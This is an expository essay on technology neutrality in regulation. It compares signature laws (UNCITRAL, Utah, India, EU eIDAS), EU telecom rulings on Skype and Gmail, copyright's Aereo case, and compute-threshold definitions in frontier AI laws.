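# Technology neutrality in regulation and the frontier AI laws that depart from it

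## What technology neutrality means and how AI law describes models

Technology neutrality is the principle that law should address what a technology does, or the result it must achieve, without favouring or burdening any particular technology. It shaped the first international rules on electronic signatures in the 1990s and has guided European telecommunications law since 2002. Recent laws on advanced artificial intelligence in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois depart from it by singling out certain models based on the amount of computing used to make them, often in combination with the developer's revenue. Judging that departure depends on what neutrality requires, and the people who invoke it disagree about that.

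Two signature rules show the difference between technology-neutral and technology-specific law. In 1996 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on electronic commerce for countries to copy. Under its Article 7, reproduced in UNCITRAL's *Possible future work on electronic commerce* (2007), an electronic message satisfies a legal signature requirement if the method used identifies the signer, shows that the signer approves the content, and is as reliable as the purpose requires. The article doesn't specify a method. By contrast, *The Information Technology Act, 2000*, as published in the Gazette of India, requires the signer to use an "asymmetric crypto system and hash function". A hash function condenses a record into a short string of bits that serves as its fingerprint. The asymmetric system gives the signer two mathematically linked keys,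 a private one to create the signature and a public one that anyone can use to check it.

Suppose a company invents a way of signing by iris scan that is just as hard to forge. Under Article 7 a court would ask whether the scan identifies the signer reliably enough for the deal at hand. The Indian Act in its original form gives the scan no help at all, because it puts only a digital signature of the named kind on a level with a handwritten one. This is a technology-specific rule, one whose application depends on which technology people use or how they made it. (The Act's preamble cites the UN model law, and UNCITRAL lists India among the few countries that enacted the model without keeping its neutrality.)

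The Indian rule does have an advantage, because a signer who uses the named method knows that the signature will count. Under the model law, a judge or arbitrator may have to decide afterwards whether it counts, weighing factors such as the value of the transaction, trade custom and the cost of other methods.

### Three meanings of neutrality

Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, observed that advocates of the principle use the term in different senses. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, find at least three. Their classification is useful, although the paper comes from a think tank, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, and the members that supported the project included Amazon and Microsoft, which have a stake in how Europe regulates AI.

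On one reading, neutrality means equal treatment, so the same rules should apply to technologies that do the same job. Lawyers use the term "functional equivalence" for treating a new technology like an old one because it serves the same legal purpose. Article 7 applies this idea to signatures. A handwritten signature identifies the signer and shows approval, so anything electronic that does both can replace it. Meyers and colleagues say the general principle of non-discrimination could lead to the same result in a few more steps.

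On another reading, technology neutrality means that drafters should choose words that will still fit when the technology changes. Legislatures cannot amend a statute every six months because engineers have changed their methods, and a law that changes constantly gives people little to rely on.

In the remaining sense, technology neutrality means that the state should not pick winners in the market. Companies offer different solutions and customers choose among them. Europe did the opposite with mobile telephony in the 1990s, when it imposed the GSM standard. Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, explain that the aim was to create a European market for handsets and for mobile services that worked together. They leave open whether voluntary standards would have done better, but argue that the state is more likely to choose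 wrongly when technology is changing quickly and unpredictably.

Meyers and colleagues think that the three readings give lawmakers much the same advice in practice. This looks a little optimistic given their own history of internet telephony. In 2002 an EU directive defined an "electronic communications service" as, roughly, a paid service that consists wholly or mainly in conveying signals over a network. The definition named no technology, and its drafters meant it to last. Internet calling, which Skype made familiar, came later and ran on networks that other companies operated. According to the paper, such services fell outside the definition, though in many cases they did exactly what a telephone company did for the caller. Some legal duties bound only the telephone companies, which complained about this for years.

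Equal treatment called for the same duties on traditional telephony and internet calls. But the gap in duties also left challengers freer to compete with the incumbents, and someone mainly concerned with leaving room for new technologies could reasonably prefer not to regulate a young service. Maxwell and Bourreau warn that a neutral scope lets regulators extend their authority to new markets before anyone has shown a lasting problem there. Yet exempting the newcomer also favours one technology over another. The definition was neutral in its wording but produced unequal treatment, and the maxim against picking winners could support either extending the duties or keeping the exemption. The European Electronic Communications Code of 2018 brought internet calls within the definition, when traditional telephony was already in decline.

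### Performance standards and design standards

Much of the practical argument about neutrality is over whether to write a requirement as a performance standard or a design standard. A performance standard, such as a limit on the radio interference a transmitter may cause, states the required result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. A design standard, such as a duty to use GSM equipment, prescribes the means.

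Maxwell and Bourreau generally prefer performance standards, which require a result, to rules that require a particular component. Companies can choose their own method, the rule does not become outdated when a particular technology does, and a strong firm has less to gain from lobbying to get its own product written into law. But they also acknowledge drawbacks. A small company may be unsure how to achieve a required result, whereas an instruction to install a certain component is clear. Regulators also usually find it harder to measure a result than to check for a component. Performance standards may therefore be the wrong tool where verification is difficult and failure would be grave, such as in nuclear power plant safety.

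A rule can also take a middle course by stating the required result and giving examples of technologies that achieve it, without closing the list. The examples can be in the rule itself, but regulators more often put them in separate guidance, so a law can be neutral in its definitions and quite specific in its application. Koops (2006) recommends arrangements of this kind in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* He sees a trade-off between making law last and making clear what it requires, and suggests easing it by combining abstract and concrete rules at different levels and periodically evaluating the mix. Meyers and colleagues add that an expert authority can revise its guidelines far more quickly than a parliament can amend a statute.

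An official who enforces a law must decide whether it covers a particular product. When a statute is worded generally, the legislature leaves that decision to others. For this reason, the doctoral thesis *Delegating the law of artificial intelligence* treats technology-neutral regulation as delegation, and it finds that this leaves gaps in competence and legitimacy.

### Systems, models and compute

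The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, began as a fairly technology-neutral law. Its basic unit is the AI system, defined as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The definition does not depend on how the system gained the ability to infer, so it can cover a program that reasons from encoded logic as well as one that learned from labelled examples or by trial and error. Meyers and colleagues judge the European Commission's later guidelines on this definition to be less neutral than the Act itself.

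An AI model is the component that turns input into output. It becomes a system when someone adds the other components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on GPT models, and Microsoft has also built its Copilot on them. Because many companies can build systems on the same model, it matters whether a law places its duties on the maker of the model or the maker of the system.

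Developers train a model by having a computer adjust a very large set of numbers, called parameters, step by step until the model does well on its training data. The training data for a task-specific model describe the task. A bank that wants to predict defaults, for instance, trains its model on past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. General-purpose models are trained differently, as Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. The developer takes an enormous body of text, hides words in it or cuts it off, and has the model predict what is missing. Engineers call this self-supervision. Nobody has to label the data, because the text itself contains the answers. Through this training, the model builds an internal representation of language that is useful for many tasks it wasn't specifically trained to do. Another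 company can then adapt the model to its own needs with a little further training, called fine-tuning, without knowing how the original developer built it.

Training takes a great deal of arithmetic. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single step such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these steps. It measures an amount of work, not a speed, so a slow computer that runs for longer can reach the same figure as a fast one. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten: 10^23 is a one followed by 23 zeros, and 10^25 is a hundred times as much. After training, the model still needs computing power each time it answers or acts. Engineers call this phase inference and the power it uses inference compute. (The word has nothing to do with the "infers" in the AI Act's definition, which describes what a system does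 with its input.)

The AI Act's concept of a general-purpose AI model becomes more specific from statute to guidance. The Act defines such a model by its significant generality and its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The definition includes models trained with self-supervision but does not require that method. A recital, part of the explanatory preamble, points to models with at least a billion parameters. The Commission's 2025 guidelines give an "indicative criterion" of more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute, together with the ability to generate language, images or video. Meyers and colleagues locate the break with neutrality in these guidelines. For its strictest tier of models, however, the Act puts a compute figure in the statute itself.

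American state laws use a different label, "frontier model", which they define mainly as a model whose training compute exceeds a stated number. In ordinary speech, the phrase means one of the most capable models. The two groups overlap but need not be the same.

### Proxies and the cases they get wrong

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is an easily measured proxy for the model's capabilities and the risk that comes with them, which are what legislators care about. Proxies are common and legitimate. The AI Act, for example, classes systems as high-risk mostly by their intended use, which is also a proxy for danger.

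A general-purpose model has no single intended use. The same model may draft a contract, screen tenants and write a children's story, and each use raises its own legal concerns. Wang and colleagues argue that these uses share mostly technical properties, like the model's size and the compute behind it, so a regulator who wants to act on the model itself has little else to base rules on. They consider these properties easy to define and measure but often poor proxies for harm, which depends on how people use the model. Meyers and colleagues are more open to technical criteria in principle. They hold that neutrality allows different treatment of different technologies when there is an objective reason for it, and that a technical criterion that tracks risk reasonably well can be such a reason. But they question whether training compute will continue to track risk.

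A law that relies on a proxy can be under-inclusive, leaving out cases it should cover, or over-inclusive, covering cases it need not. Wang and colleagues argue that compute thresholds can do both, since a bot that spreads misinformation may use too little compute to be covered, while a harmless climate model may use enough. The climate example is an objection only to laws that use compute alone. The Commission's guidelines also require a model to be general, and they describe models that exceed the compute threshold but do not qualify because their range of outputs is too narrow.

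Strictly, these errors come from using rules instead of standards, not from technology-specific law as such, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. A rule fixes the answer in advance, as a speed limit does, while a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves it to judgment. A limit of 50 kilometres an hour is neutral about car technology, yet it catches a careful driver who exceeds it on an empty road and misses one who is dangerous at 45. Wang and colleagues add that technology-specific laws tend to be rules, because legislators choose such laws for ease of administration and because technical specifications are usually numerical.

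### Neutral between what?

Any law about AI singles out a technology. Meyers and colleagues make this point about the AI Act and regard it as a sign that the neutrality principle was never absolute. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, objected to the same fact. According to Tavenner, in *AI Act Should Be Tech-Neutral to Avoid Slowing Innovation, New Report Argues*, it accused the Commission's original proposal of violating neutrality by defining AI broadly, and it wanted a level playing field between processes that use AI and processes that do not. The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because they compare different things. A law can be more or less neutral depending on the level at which one makes the comparison.

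A bank could leave loan decisions to a clerk, a program that reasons from encoded lending knowledge, a model trained on past repayments, or a general-purpose model. A ban on discriminatory lending covers all four. The AI Act's definition of an AI system excludes the clerk and is neutral among the other three. If the legislature answered a complaint that the definition is too broad by narrowing it to systems that learn from data, it would also exclude the program that uses encoded knowledge, and the law would favour one kind of AI over another. A rule for models above a stated amount of training compute covers at most the general-purpose model. It can also cover one general-purpose model but not another that would give the bank equally good answers and took less compute to train.

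## How electronic signature and telecom laws applied neutrality

Lawmakers tried technology-specific and neutral rules for electronic signatures within two years of each other. Utah enacted its Digital Signature Act in March 1995 and built it around public-key cryptography, which uses paired private and public keys and which India later wrote into its own statute. UNCITRAL's neutral model law followed in 1996. European telecommunications law provides a longer test of neutrality, because for eighteen years a single neutral definition had to be applied to services that worked quite differently from those of a telephone company.

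### Utah's choice of a technology

Public-key cryptography can show which key made a signature, but not whose key it is. A forger can generate a pair of keys, publish the public one as Alice's and sign with the private one, and anyone who checks the signature will take it for hers. The usual remedy is a certification authority, an organisation that checks who Alice is and issues a certificate linking her to her public key. *Misplaced Priorities* (Biddle, 1996) describes how Utah wrote this arrangement into law. The state licensed certification authorities, required them to use trustworthy computer systems and made most of them post a bond or a letter of credit. A state agency certified the authorities themselves.

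Certification authorities did not have to be licensed, but the Act's benefits applied only to certificates from licensed ones. A digital signature met any legal signature requirement if the recipient could verify it with such a certificate and the signer had meant to sign. This did not apply if the recipient had notice that the signer had neglected her duties or had no right to the key. In a dispute, the court had to presume that the signature belonged to the person named in the certificate and that she had intended to sign. That person could still argue that a thief had used her key, but she had to produce the evidence.

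Biddle objected more to how the Act divided losses than to the cryptography. Users had to take reasonable care of their private keys and faced potentially unlimited losses. A licensed authority that had followed the rules owed nothing for a forged signature, and for certain errors in a certificate it owed no more than an amount stated in the certificate. Because the legislature chose a technology, it also had to set the terms of business for an industry that barely existed. The 1995 version limited licences to a short list that included lawyers, financial institutions and title companies, but the legislature amended the Act in 1996 to drop that restriction.

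Utah's Act favoured digital signatures but did not outlaw other kinds. The drafters' commentary, which Biddle quotes, accepts that another mark could count as a signature under other law, such as the commercial code's test of whether a person adopted it intending to authenticate a writing. Someone who used another method did not get the Act's presumption in court and had to prove the signature in the ordinary way. UNCITRAL's 2007 survey makes the Act look stricter than it was by mentioning Utah's technology bias alongside countries that recognised only digital signatures.

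For a while the Act served as a template, and Biddle counts five other states that had enacted or were considering bills modelled on it by the spring of 1996. A committee of the American Bar Association had planned to publish its own model act but postponed it indefinitely. One member told Biddle that most of the committee thought legislation like Utah's was unnecessary.

### The American turn to neutral rules

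In 2000 Utah's legislature enacted a neutral statute alongside the old one. Its core provision, in the Utah Legislature's *Legal recognition of electronic records, electronic signatures, and electronic contracts* (2000), reads: "If a law requires a signature, an electronic signature satisfies the law." Any electronic sound, symbol or process counts as a signature if a person attaches it to a record and intends to sign. The statute was Utah's version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which was drafted for all the states. By early 2007 UNCITRAL listed 46 that had enacted it. The uniform act goes further than UNCITRAL's model law by setting no standard of reliability for the signature. If someone denies having signed, the other side may prove that they did in any manner. The official comments give the example of a name typed into an emailed purchase order.

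Congress passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act, known as E-SIGN, in the same year. It gives electronic signatures legal effect in interstate and foreign commerce. A state may replace the federal rule by adopting the uniform act or by writing its own requirements, but those requirements may not demand a specific technology or give it greater legal effect. Utah's courtroom presumptions for certified digital signatures were hard to reconcile with this restriction.

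Utah repealed the Digital Signature Act in 2006. The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* attributes the repeal to the neutral laws of 2000, which were at odds with the state's commitment to one technology, public-key signatures, and to that technology's failure to catch on in Utah. The association still says public-key signatures are widely regarded as among the safest methods available, and Utah notaries may continue to use them. UNCITRAL worried that technology-specific laws lock in requirements before a technology matures, but it conceded in 2007 that the maturity of public-key systems had by then partly weakened this objection.

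Utah's repeal is weak evidence that legislators choose bad technology, because the technology Utah chose was sound. The state seems to have misjudged how many people would take the trouble to use it.

### Functional equivalence in the UNCITRAL model laws

UNCITRAL based its 1996 model law on legal requirements rather than the available techniques. As UNCITRAL (1999) explains in the accompanying guide, the drafters took a rule made for paper, such as a duty to sign, and listed what the paper version achieves. They then picked out the basic functions and wrote criteria that an electronic message could also meet. The guide adds that this should not lead to stricter security for electronic documents than for paper ones.

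A handwritten signature can identify a person, show that she took part in signing, connect her with the content, express her intention to be bound, and prove that she was in a given place at a given time. Article 7 applies the method to only two of these functions, identification and approval of the content. Leaving out the others was a choice, and a different choice would have admitted different technologies.

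Paper signatures come in grades, from a stamp or printed letterhead, which some countries accept for certain contracts, to a signature confirmed by witnesses. The guide says it might be desirable to develop an electronic equivalent for each grade, because that would give users more certainty. UNCITRAL decided against this because detailed standards might tie the law to the technology of the time. It instead adopted Article 7's flexible reliability test, for which the guide lists thirteen factors before adding "any other relevant factor". An agreement between the parties to use a certain method is also a factor, but it doesn't settle whether the method is reliable.

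In 2001 UNCITRAL tried to restore some of the missing certainty with a new text, which appears in the UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Electronic Signatures* (2002). Its article on the equal treatment of signature technologies forbids applying the law in a way that denies legal effect to a sufficiently reliable method, although the parties may agree on narrower terms. The text keeps the reliability test, but a signature now counts as reliable if the data used to create it belong to the signer alone and were under her sole control, and if any later alteration of the signature is detectable. Where the signature requirement also serves to protect the document, changes to the document must be detectable as well. A signer whose method fails these criteria may prove its reliability in some other way, and an opponent may offer evidence against a method that passes. An enacting state can also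 name a body to decide in advance which signatures are reliable enough.

The 2001 model law treats technologies equally, and these criteria name none, but its drafters plainly had public-key cryptography in mind. "Signature creation data" that one person controls describes a private key much better than it describes handwriting. Other articles set out the duties of those who issue certificates and those who rely on them, which makes sense mainly for systems like Utah's.

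### The European two-tier rule

The European Union combined both approaches in its 1999 directive on electronic signatures, from which UNCITRAL quotes the main provisions. At the lower tier, a court may not refuse a signature legal effect, or exclude it as evidence, solely because it is electronic or lacks a particular certificate. The upper tier gives a signature the same legal effect as a handwritten one, but only if it meets three requirements:

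- It is an "advanced" signature, which means that it is linked uniquely to the signer, can identify her, was made by means under her sole control, and reveals any later change to the data.
- It rests on a "qualified certificate", one that meets set standards.
- The signer created it with a secure device.

Singapore had adopted a similar scheme in 1998 that named the technology more explicitly. Its statute automatically treated a digital signature with a trustworthy certificate as secure. UNCITRAL found that laws of this type usually define the upper tier in terms of public-key technology. It saw some merit in the arrangement, because the parties can decide whether a more secure method is worth its cost and inconvenience.

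The EU kept this structure in 2014, when it replaced the directive with a regulation known as eIDAS. Courts still may not reject an electronic signature merely because it is electronic or falls short of the top class, called "qualified", and a qualified signature still has the legal effect of a handwritten one.

### One signature under three sets of rules

Suppose a dealer sells $40,000 worth of office chairs, and the buyer signs the order with a stylus on a tablet. Software stores the image of her signature in the file. (Products that captured handwriting electronically already existed in the mid-1990s, and Biddle mentions one.) Prices then fall, and the buyer denies signing.

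The dealer cannot use Utah's 1995 Act because he has no certificate from a licensed authority. He must rely on other Utah law and prove that the buyer made the mark and meant it as a signature. If she had used a certified digital signature, a court would have presumed both, and she would have had to show that someone else used her key.

A court applying the 1996 UNCITRAL model law would first ask whether the stylus signature identifies the buyer and shows her approval, which it probably does. The court would then ask whether the method was reliable enough for this order, given its value, the parties' earlier dealings, the custom of the trade and the cost of a better method. The same signature might be enough between regular partners in the furniture business but would not be enough between strangers selling an office building. The 2001 model law gives the dealer an easier way to prove reliability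 if he can satisfy its criteria, but the requirement of sole control is a problem because whoever holds the stored image might be able to paste it into another document. He can still prove reliability by other means.

In the EU, the court must not reject the signature solely because it lacks a qualified certificate, but the signature does not automatically have the same legal effect as a handwritten one. The dealer has to argue for that effect under national law, which he could have avoided by asking for a qualified signature.

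The sale of the chairs could therefore stand under all three laws. The laws differ mostly in how much the dealer knows on the day of the order and what he has to prove later. India's original statute was a much harsher technology-specific law than Utah's.

### Networks and services in EU telecom law

Directive 2002/21, the framework for EU telecommunications law from 2002, defined communications networks by their function, covering systems that transmit signals by wire, radio, optical or other electromagnetic means, whatever information they carry. Regulators therefore did not have to distinguish legally between copper, fibre and radio. Article 8 required governments to take "the utmost account of the desirability" of technologically neutral regulation, which gave neutrality weight but did not forbid technology-specific rules. Radio frequencies had separate provisions.

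The definition of a communications service was narrower, covering only services that consisted "wholly or mainly in the conveyance of signals" on those networks. It excluded services that provide or edit content because the legislature wanted to regulate transmission and content separately.

This wording is neutral between copper and fibre, but it defines a service by what the provider does, which is carry signals, rather than by what the customer gets, such as a conversation. The distinction matters little as long as the company that sells the call also carries it. An explanatory recital lists voice telephony and "electronic mail conveyance services" as covered, which suggests that the drafters also thought of email as something a carrier delivers.

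### The Skype and Gmail judgments

Skype's software let users talk to each other over the internet for free. A paid feature, SkypeOut, let them call ordinary telephone numbers. In 2011 the Belgian telecom regulator asked Skype to register SkypeOut as a communications service. Skype refused, arguing that other operators, not Skype, transmitted the signals. The regulator fined it 223,454 euros in 2016, and Skype's challenge reached the Court of Justice of the EU, which decided *Skype v IBPT* on 5 June 2019.

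The court ruled against Skype. It relied on an earlier ruling that the test is who is responsible to the customer for the transmission, regardless of who owns the infrastructure. A SkypeOut call travelled over the internet to a gateway and then over the telephone network. Skype paid the telephone operators to complete calls, under agreements without which no call could have got through. The caller had a contract with Skype and paid Skype, but had no contract with those operators, so Skype was responsible for the transmission on the telephone network.

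The court also rejected Skype's further arguments. SkypeOut was only an optional feature of a larger program, but it worked independently of the rest. Skype's terms of use disclaimed responsibility for conveying signals, but the court said the directive would lose all meaning if a provider could escape it with such a clause. SkypeOut counted as a communications service even though the caller's internet access was already one.

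Meyers and colleagues' account that internet telephony fell outside the 2002 definition is therefore wrong about calls of this kind. It may be right about free calls between computers, which were not at issue in the case. The court mentioned them when discussing the rest of Skype's bundle, and said there that services such as text messaging and screen sharing did not qualify because they did not mainly convey signals. That statement can be read as including the free calls.

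Eight days later the same chamber decided the Gmail case, *Google LLC contro Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2019). The German regulator had classified Gmail as a telecommunications service, and this time the provider's challenge succeeded. Bird & Bird's *The Gmail judgment of the Court of Justice*, a law firm's commentary, explains that the judges accepted that Google takes part in conveying signals, since its servers break messages into packets, send them out to the open internet and receive others. But this did not make Gmail a service that consists wholly or mainly in conveyance. According to a summary on Mondaq, the court reasoned that responsibility for the transmission lay with the sender's and recipient's internet access providers and the operators of the networks in between.

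Google also ran its own communications networks in Germany. The law firm Wiggin reports that the court thought Google might have to register those activities, but that they did not turn all of its web services into communications services. Google's email service stayed outside the definition, which looks odd next to the Skype case, because Skype fell within it despite carrying no signals itself.

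Each judgment is defensible on the wording of the directive, and they differ because the two networks work differently. A call to a telephone number has to pass through an operator that charges for completing it, so Skype needed contracts, and those contracts made it responsible. Email needs no such agreement with each recipient's carrier. Clifford Chance's *Google's Gmail does not constitute an "electronic communications service"* (2020) points out that the classification can have far-reaching consequences for a provider's duties on data protection and security. But a customer's interest in confidential messages doesn't depend on whether the provider pays termination fees.

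The general wording also caused delay. Eight years passed between the Belgian regulator's first letter and an authoritative answer about SkypeOut.

### What the 2018 Code changed

By the time the court ruled, the legislature had already adopted a new definition. The European Electronic Communications Code of 2018, which replaced Directive 2002/21 on 21 December 2020, adds a category of "interpersonal communications services". These services qualify because they let people exchange information with recipients of their choice, regardless of who is responsible for the signals. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2019) gives email, internet calls and messaging as examples. McKenna, writing soon after the judgments, expected Skype and Gmail to fall into the new category.

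This brought the law closer to functional equivalence, since it now groups services by what customers use them for. However, the Code keeps the older test for a residual category of services that consist wholly or mainly in conveying signals, and Davis Wright Tremaine warned that the status of some non-interpersonal internet services would remain unclear. The Code also places lighter duties on services that do not connect callers to public telephone numbers than on those that do. The law therefore still partly distinguishes a free Skype call from SkypeOut, although both are now communications services.

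### Hidden assumptions and specific layers

The telecom definition was neutral about the medium but assumed a certain industry structure. UNCITRAL's drafters made similar assumptions in the 1996 model law, though they were more aware of them. They wrote it with constant reference to email and to electronic data interchange, in which companies' computers exchange orders and invoices in an agreed format. The 1996 guide stated that the commission would monitor technical developments and might amend the law. A 2005 convention updated several of the general provisions for internet-based technologies (UNCITRAL, 2026). Neutral drafting delayed the revision by some years but did not make it unnecessary.

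The merger has also reopened the question of how to handle the more specific rules. A 2022 model law on identity management and trust services updated parts of the 2001 text but left out its provisions on enhanced signature methods, and UNCITRAL's secretariat has yet to settle how those provisions would apply in a combined law. Legislators keep returning to specific rules because general criteria alone leave users unsure where they stand. Europe has had such rules for signatures since 1999, and Utah gave up its own only after the market had ignored them.

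In signature law this layer is optional. A person who stays out of it loses only some certainty, so a badly chosen technology does limited harm. The frontier AI laws instead impose mandatory duties on companies that meet their technical criteria, which gives a company just below the criteria a reason to stay there.

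## When a technology-specific rule is justified

Legislators who ask for neutral rules may want equal treatment, lasting laws or a state that does not pick winners. In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard (2021) report that Koops identified another aim, achieving a particular effect. Neutral wording guarantees none of these. Reed questioned whether neutrality achieves what legislators want from it, and Crootof and Ard cite him as saying that a neutral rule can still discriminate indirectly. They also give the example of laws that make trucks stop regularly so that the driver can sleep, which cover every kind of truck but make no sense for one that drives itself.

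Koops would balance durability against certainty by considering what the rule is for, how fast the technology is changing, how urgently people need to know their legal position, and how much room the wording leaves for interpretation. These criteria can conflict. A fast-changing technology calls for abstract wording, but its makers are also the most anxious to know what the law requires.

### Relying on existing law

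A new technology may not need a new rule. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the general law of contract, crime and liability for harm already covers most of what people do with new inventions. He sees a recurring pattern, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. Legislators act before they can know how the technology will develop, so they may lock in an early design. Large companies are well organised to shape the rules, because each gains a lot from a favourable clause while the burden is spread thinly over everyone else. Once an agency has issued detailed rules, it must go through so much procedure to change them that it tends to leave them alone or resort to informal guidance. Dickinson does not rule out new law, but he wants it to be rare, modest and general.

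Extending an old rule to a new technology can also fail badly when the differences between the new technology and the old one make the rule impossible to obey. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 applied the rules for surface warships to submarines, barring them from sinking an enemy merchant ship without first ensuring the safety of its passengers and crew. A submarine has no room for those people and cannot safely escort the captured ship to port. Crootof and Ard report that navies widely ignored the requirement in the Second World War, though the treaties technically still bind the states that joined them.

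Dickinson would rely on judges, who work case by case and can correct a bad analogy later. But a court usually acts after someone has suffered harm and sued, which is a poor safeguard if the harm is very large. An early analogy can also be hard to reverse, as Crootof and Ard point out, because the choice of legal category influences how the technology then develops. Dickinson's complaints about lobbying and slow agencies apply to any statute whose details an agency has to fill in, and a generally worded statute leaves more of them to the agency, so these complaints do not favour neutral statutes over specific ones.

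### Certainty and the choice of who decides

Specific wording matters a great deal in criminal law, where a person who misjudges the rule may go to prison. When a statute lists forbidden weapons or drugs, people can know in advance what they may not own.

For businesses, vague wording mostly costs money. Small companies may struggle to work out how to meet a general standard, as Maxwell and Bourreau noted, and large ones may put off investing. Established telephone companies in Europe complained that they could not tell how far they would have to open new fibre networks to competitors, and that this held back their plans. Their complaint led to a debate about exempting some new networks for a time. (A company that hopes for an exemption has a reason to exaggerate its uncertainty.)

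Companies can also exploit general wording because it leaves room for interpretation. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields websites from liability for what their users post, and American courts have read it as a protection for free speech. Crootof and Ard note that Airbnb nonetheless invoked it against restrictions on short-term rentals. A narrower provision would have given the company less basis for that argument.

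Ohm (2025), in *Focusing Privacy Law*, prefers narrow statutes partly because a general privacy law leaves the details to agencies, and he considers American agencies poorly placed to supply them. The privacy division of the Federal Trade Commission has only 40 to 45 employees, and the Supreme Court reduced the power of agencies in three decisions in 2024. If the legislature settles the details, the agency can spend its resources on enforcement. But the laws Ohm recommends are narrow without singling out a technology. An Illinois statute protects biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, whoever processes them, and one in Washington State protects health data. Legislators can often make a law clearer by naming a kind of information or a use, so they may not need to name a technology.

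Scholars disagree about whether narrow laws attract more lobbying. Ohm expects them to attract less than a general privacy law would. Crootof and Ard warn that a narrow bill can pass with little notice from anyone except the companies that want it. In 2013, after intensive lobbying, California created separate rules for "transportation network companies" such as Uber and Lyft, which imposed fewer duties than the existing taxi laws.

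### Laws that expire with their technology

Technology-specific rules go out of date, and Ohm's *The Argument Against Technology Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010) treats this as an advantage. Crootof and Ard quote his example of a law on telephone use, which will not govern the internet. When a new medium arrives, the legislature has to consider it afresh. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, has a similar effect, but nobody can know whether that date will coincide with a change in the technology.

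Until the legislature acts, a statute that does not cover a new medium may leave the police without a power if it authorises surveillance, or citizens without a protection if it restricts surveillance. Ohm's argument is therefore stronger for laws that grant powers than for laws that protect people.

Legislatures may also fail to reconsider their rules. The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 governs when companies may disclose users' data and how the authorities can compel them to. Its rules are spread over three statutes, which cover intercepting communications, obtaining stored ones, and recording details such as the numbers a telephone dials. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* describes the Act as badly in need of revision. Cooper (2026), in *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence*, finds that technological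 change has exposed the Act's gaps and inconsistencies, and calls for technology-neutral rules. These gaps alone have evidently not led Congress to revise the Act coherently.

Ohm could answer that the Act never really expired. Brookings lists OpenAI among the companies the Act covers, so its terms must have been general enough to reach kinds of business that didn't exist in 1986. A narrower law would have failed sooner and more visibly. The Act's history complicates both sides' arguments, because its distinctions are outdated but its broad terms have kept it in use.

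Both sides also appeal to uncertainty about the future. Maxwell and Bourreau see it as a reason to prefer neutral standards. Crootof and Ard partly agree, because a broad rule against obvious harms gives lawmakers time to gather information before writing a more detailed one. But they also suggest that a legislature that knows little may do better with a short-lived rule, in case the rule does more harm than good. A short-lived rule limits that harm only if it actually lapses.

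### Neutral copyright law and the Aereo case

The US Copyright Act of 1976 is deliberately neutral and protects works in any medium "now known or later developed". In *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016), Greenberg argues that this neutrality defeats its own purposes. Linford summarizes the argument and replies to it in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing* (2016).

According to Linford, Greenberg finds four problems with technology-neutral law. Congress cannot predict what it will cost to apply the law to technologies that do not exist yet. As the law ages, its application becomes uncertain in more cases, partly because legislators believe a neutral law needs no updating. Judges reach different results depending on whether they look at how a technology works or at what it delivers. Finally, the law is less neutral than it appears, because applying old rights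 to new businesses tends to protect the companies that grew up with those rights.

Aereo's television service tested such a law. The company retransmitted broadcast television to paying subscribers, much as cable operators do under a licence that requires a fee. To avoid copyright liability, it used a bank of tiny antennas, each capturing a signal for one subscriber. The company could then argue that it was not performing the programmes publicly, because each transmission went to only one person. The Supreme Court ruled against Aereo in 2014. The majority found that the company had the same commercial aims as a cable operator and gave its customers much the same experience. Justice Scalia, dissenting, looked at how the equipment worked and concluded that the customers did the transmitting.

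Companies can therefore design around a neutral rule too. Crootof and Ard expect this to happen more often under specific rules, and the outcome of the case fits that view. The general wording allowed the majority to disregard the antennas, which would have been harder if the definition had been tied to a type of equipment.

Greenberg proposes replacing copyright owners' present rights with a right to exploit a work commercially through listed categories of technology and their close equivalents. An agency would decide whether a new technology belonged to one of these categories. If it did not, its maker would usually pay a fee set by the agency, and the copyright owner could not shut the business down.

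Linford replies that this would create more legal boundaries to dispute. If a sign bans vehicles from a park, someone has to decide whether a Segway is a vehicle. If the sign also lists skateboards, someone has to decide whether a Segway is close enough to a skateboard, and each further device listed adds another comparison. Judges would still have to choose whether to look at the mechanism or the result. Linford also doubts that Congress would adopt the scheme, since copyright reform had become politically toxic.

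His objection about borders is persuasive, but he keeps the idea of the fee and suggests that courts could order something like it instead of an injunction. This is probably the most useful part of Greenberg's proposal, because a list of technologies does less damage if the law also deals sensibly with those its drafters left out.

### Specific rules for equal results

*Data Protection by Design and Technology Neutral Law* (Hildebrandt and Tielemans, 2013) argues that neutral treatment sometimes requires a technology-specific rule. It separates three objectives that discussions of neutrality often conflate. The first two, leaving room for innovation and making laws last, are familiar. The third is compensation, which requires the law to respond with a rule aimed at a particular design when that design threatens the substance of a human right. One of the paper's examples is the EU's 2009 directive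 on cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning browser.

A newspaper publisher doesn't know which articles its print readers look at, but it can record every page its online readers open. Advertisers may also be able to follow online readers to other websites. A rule about cookies burdens only online publishers, but it brings their readers closer to the privacy that print readers have without any law.

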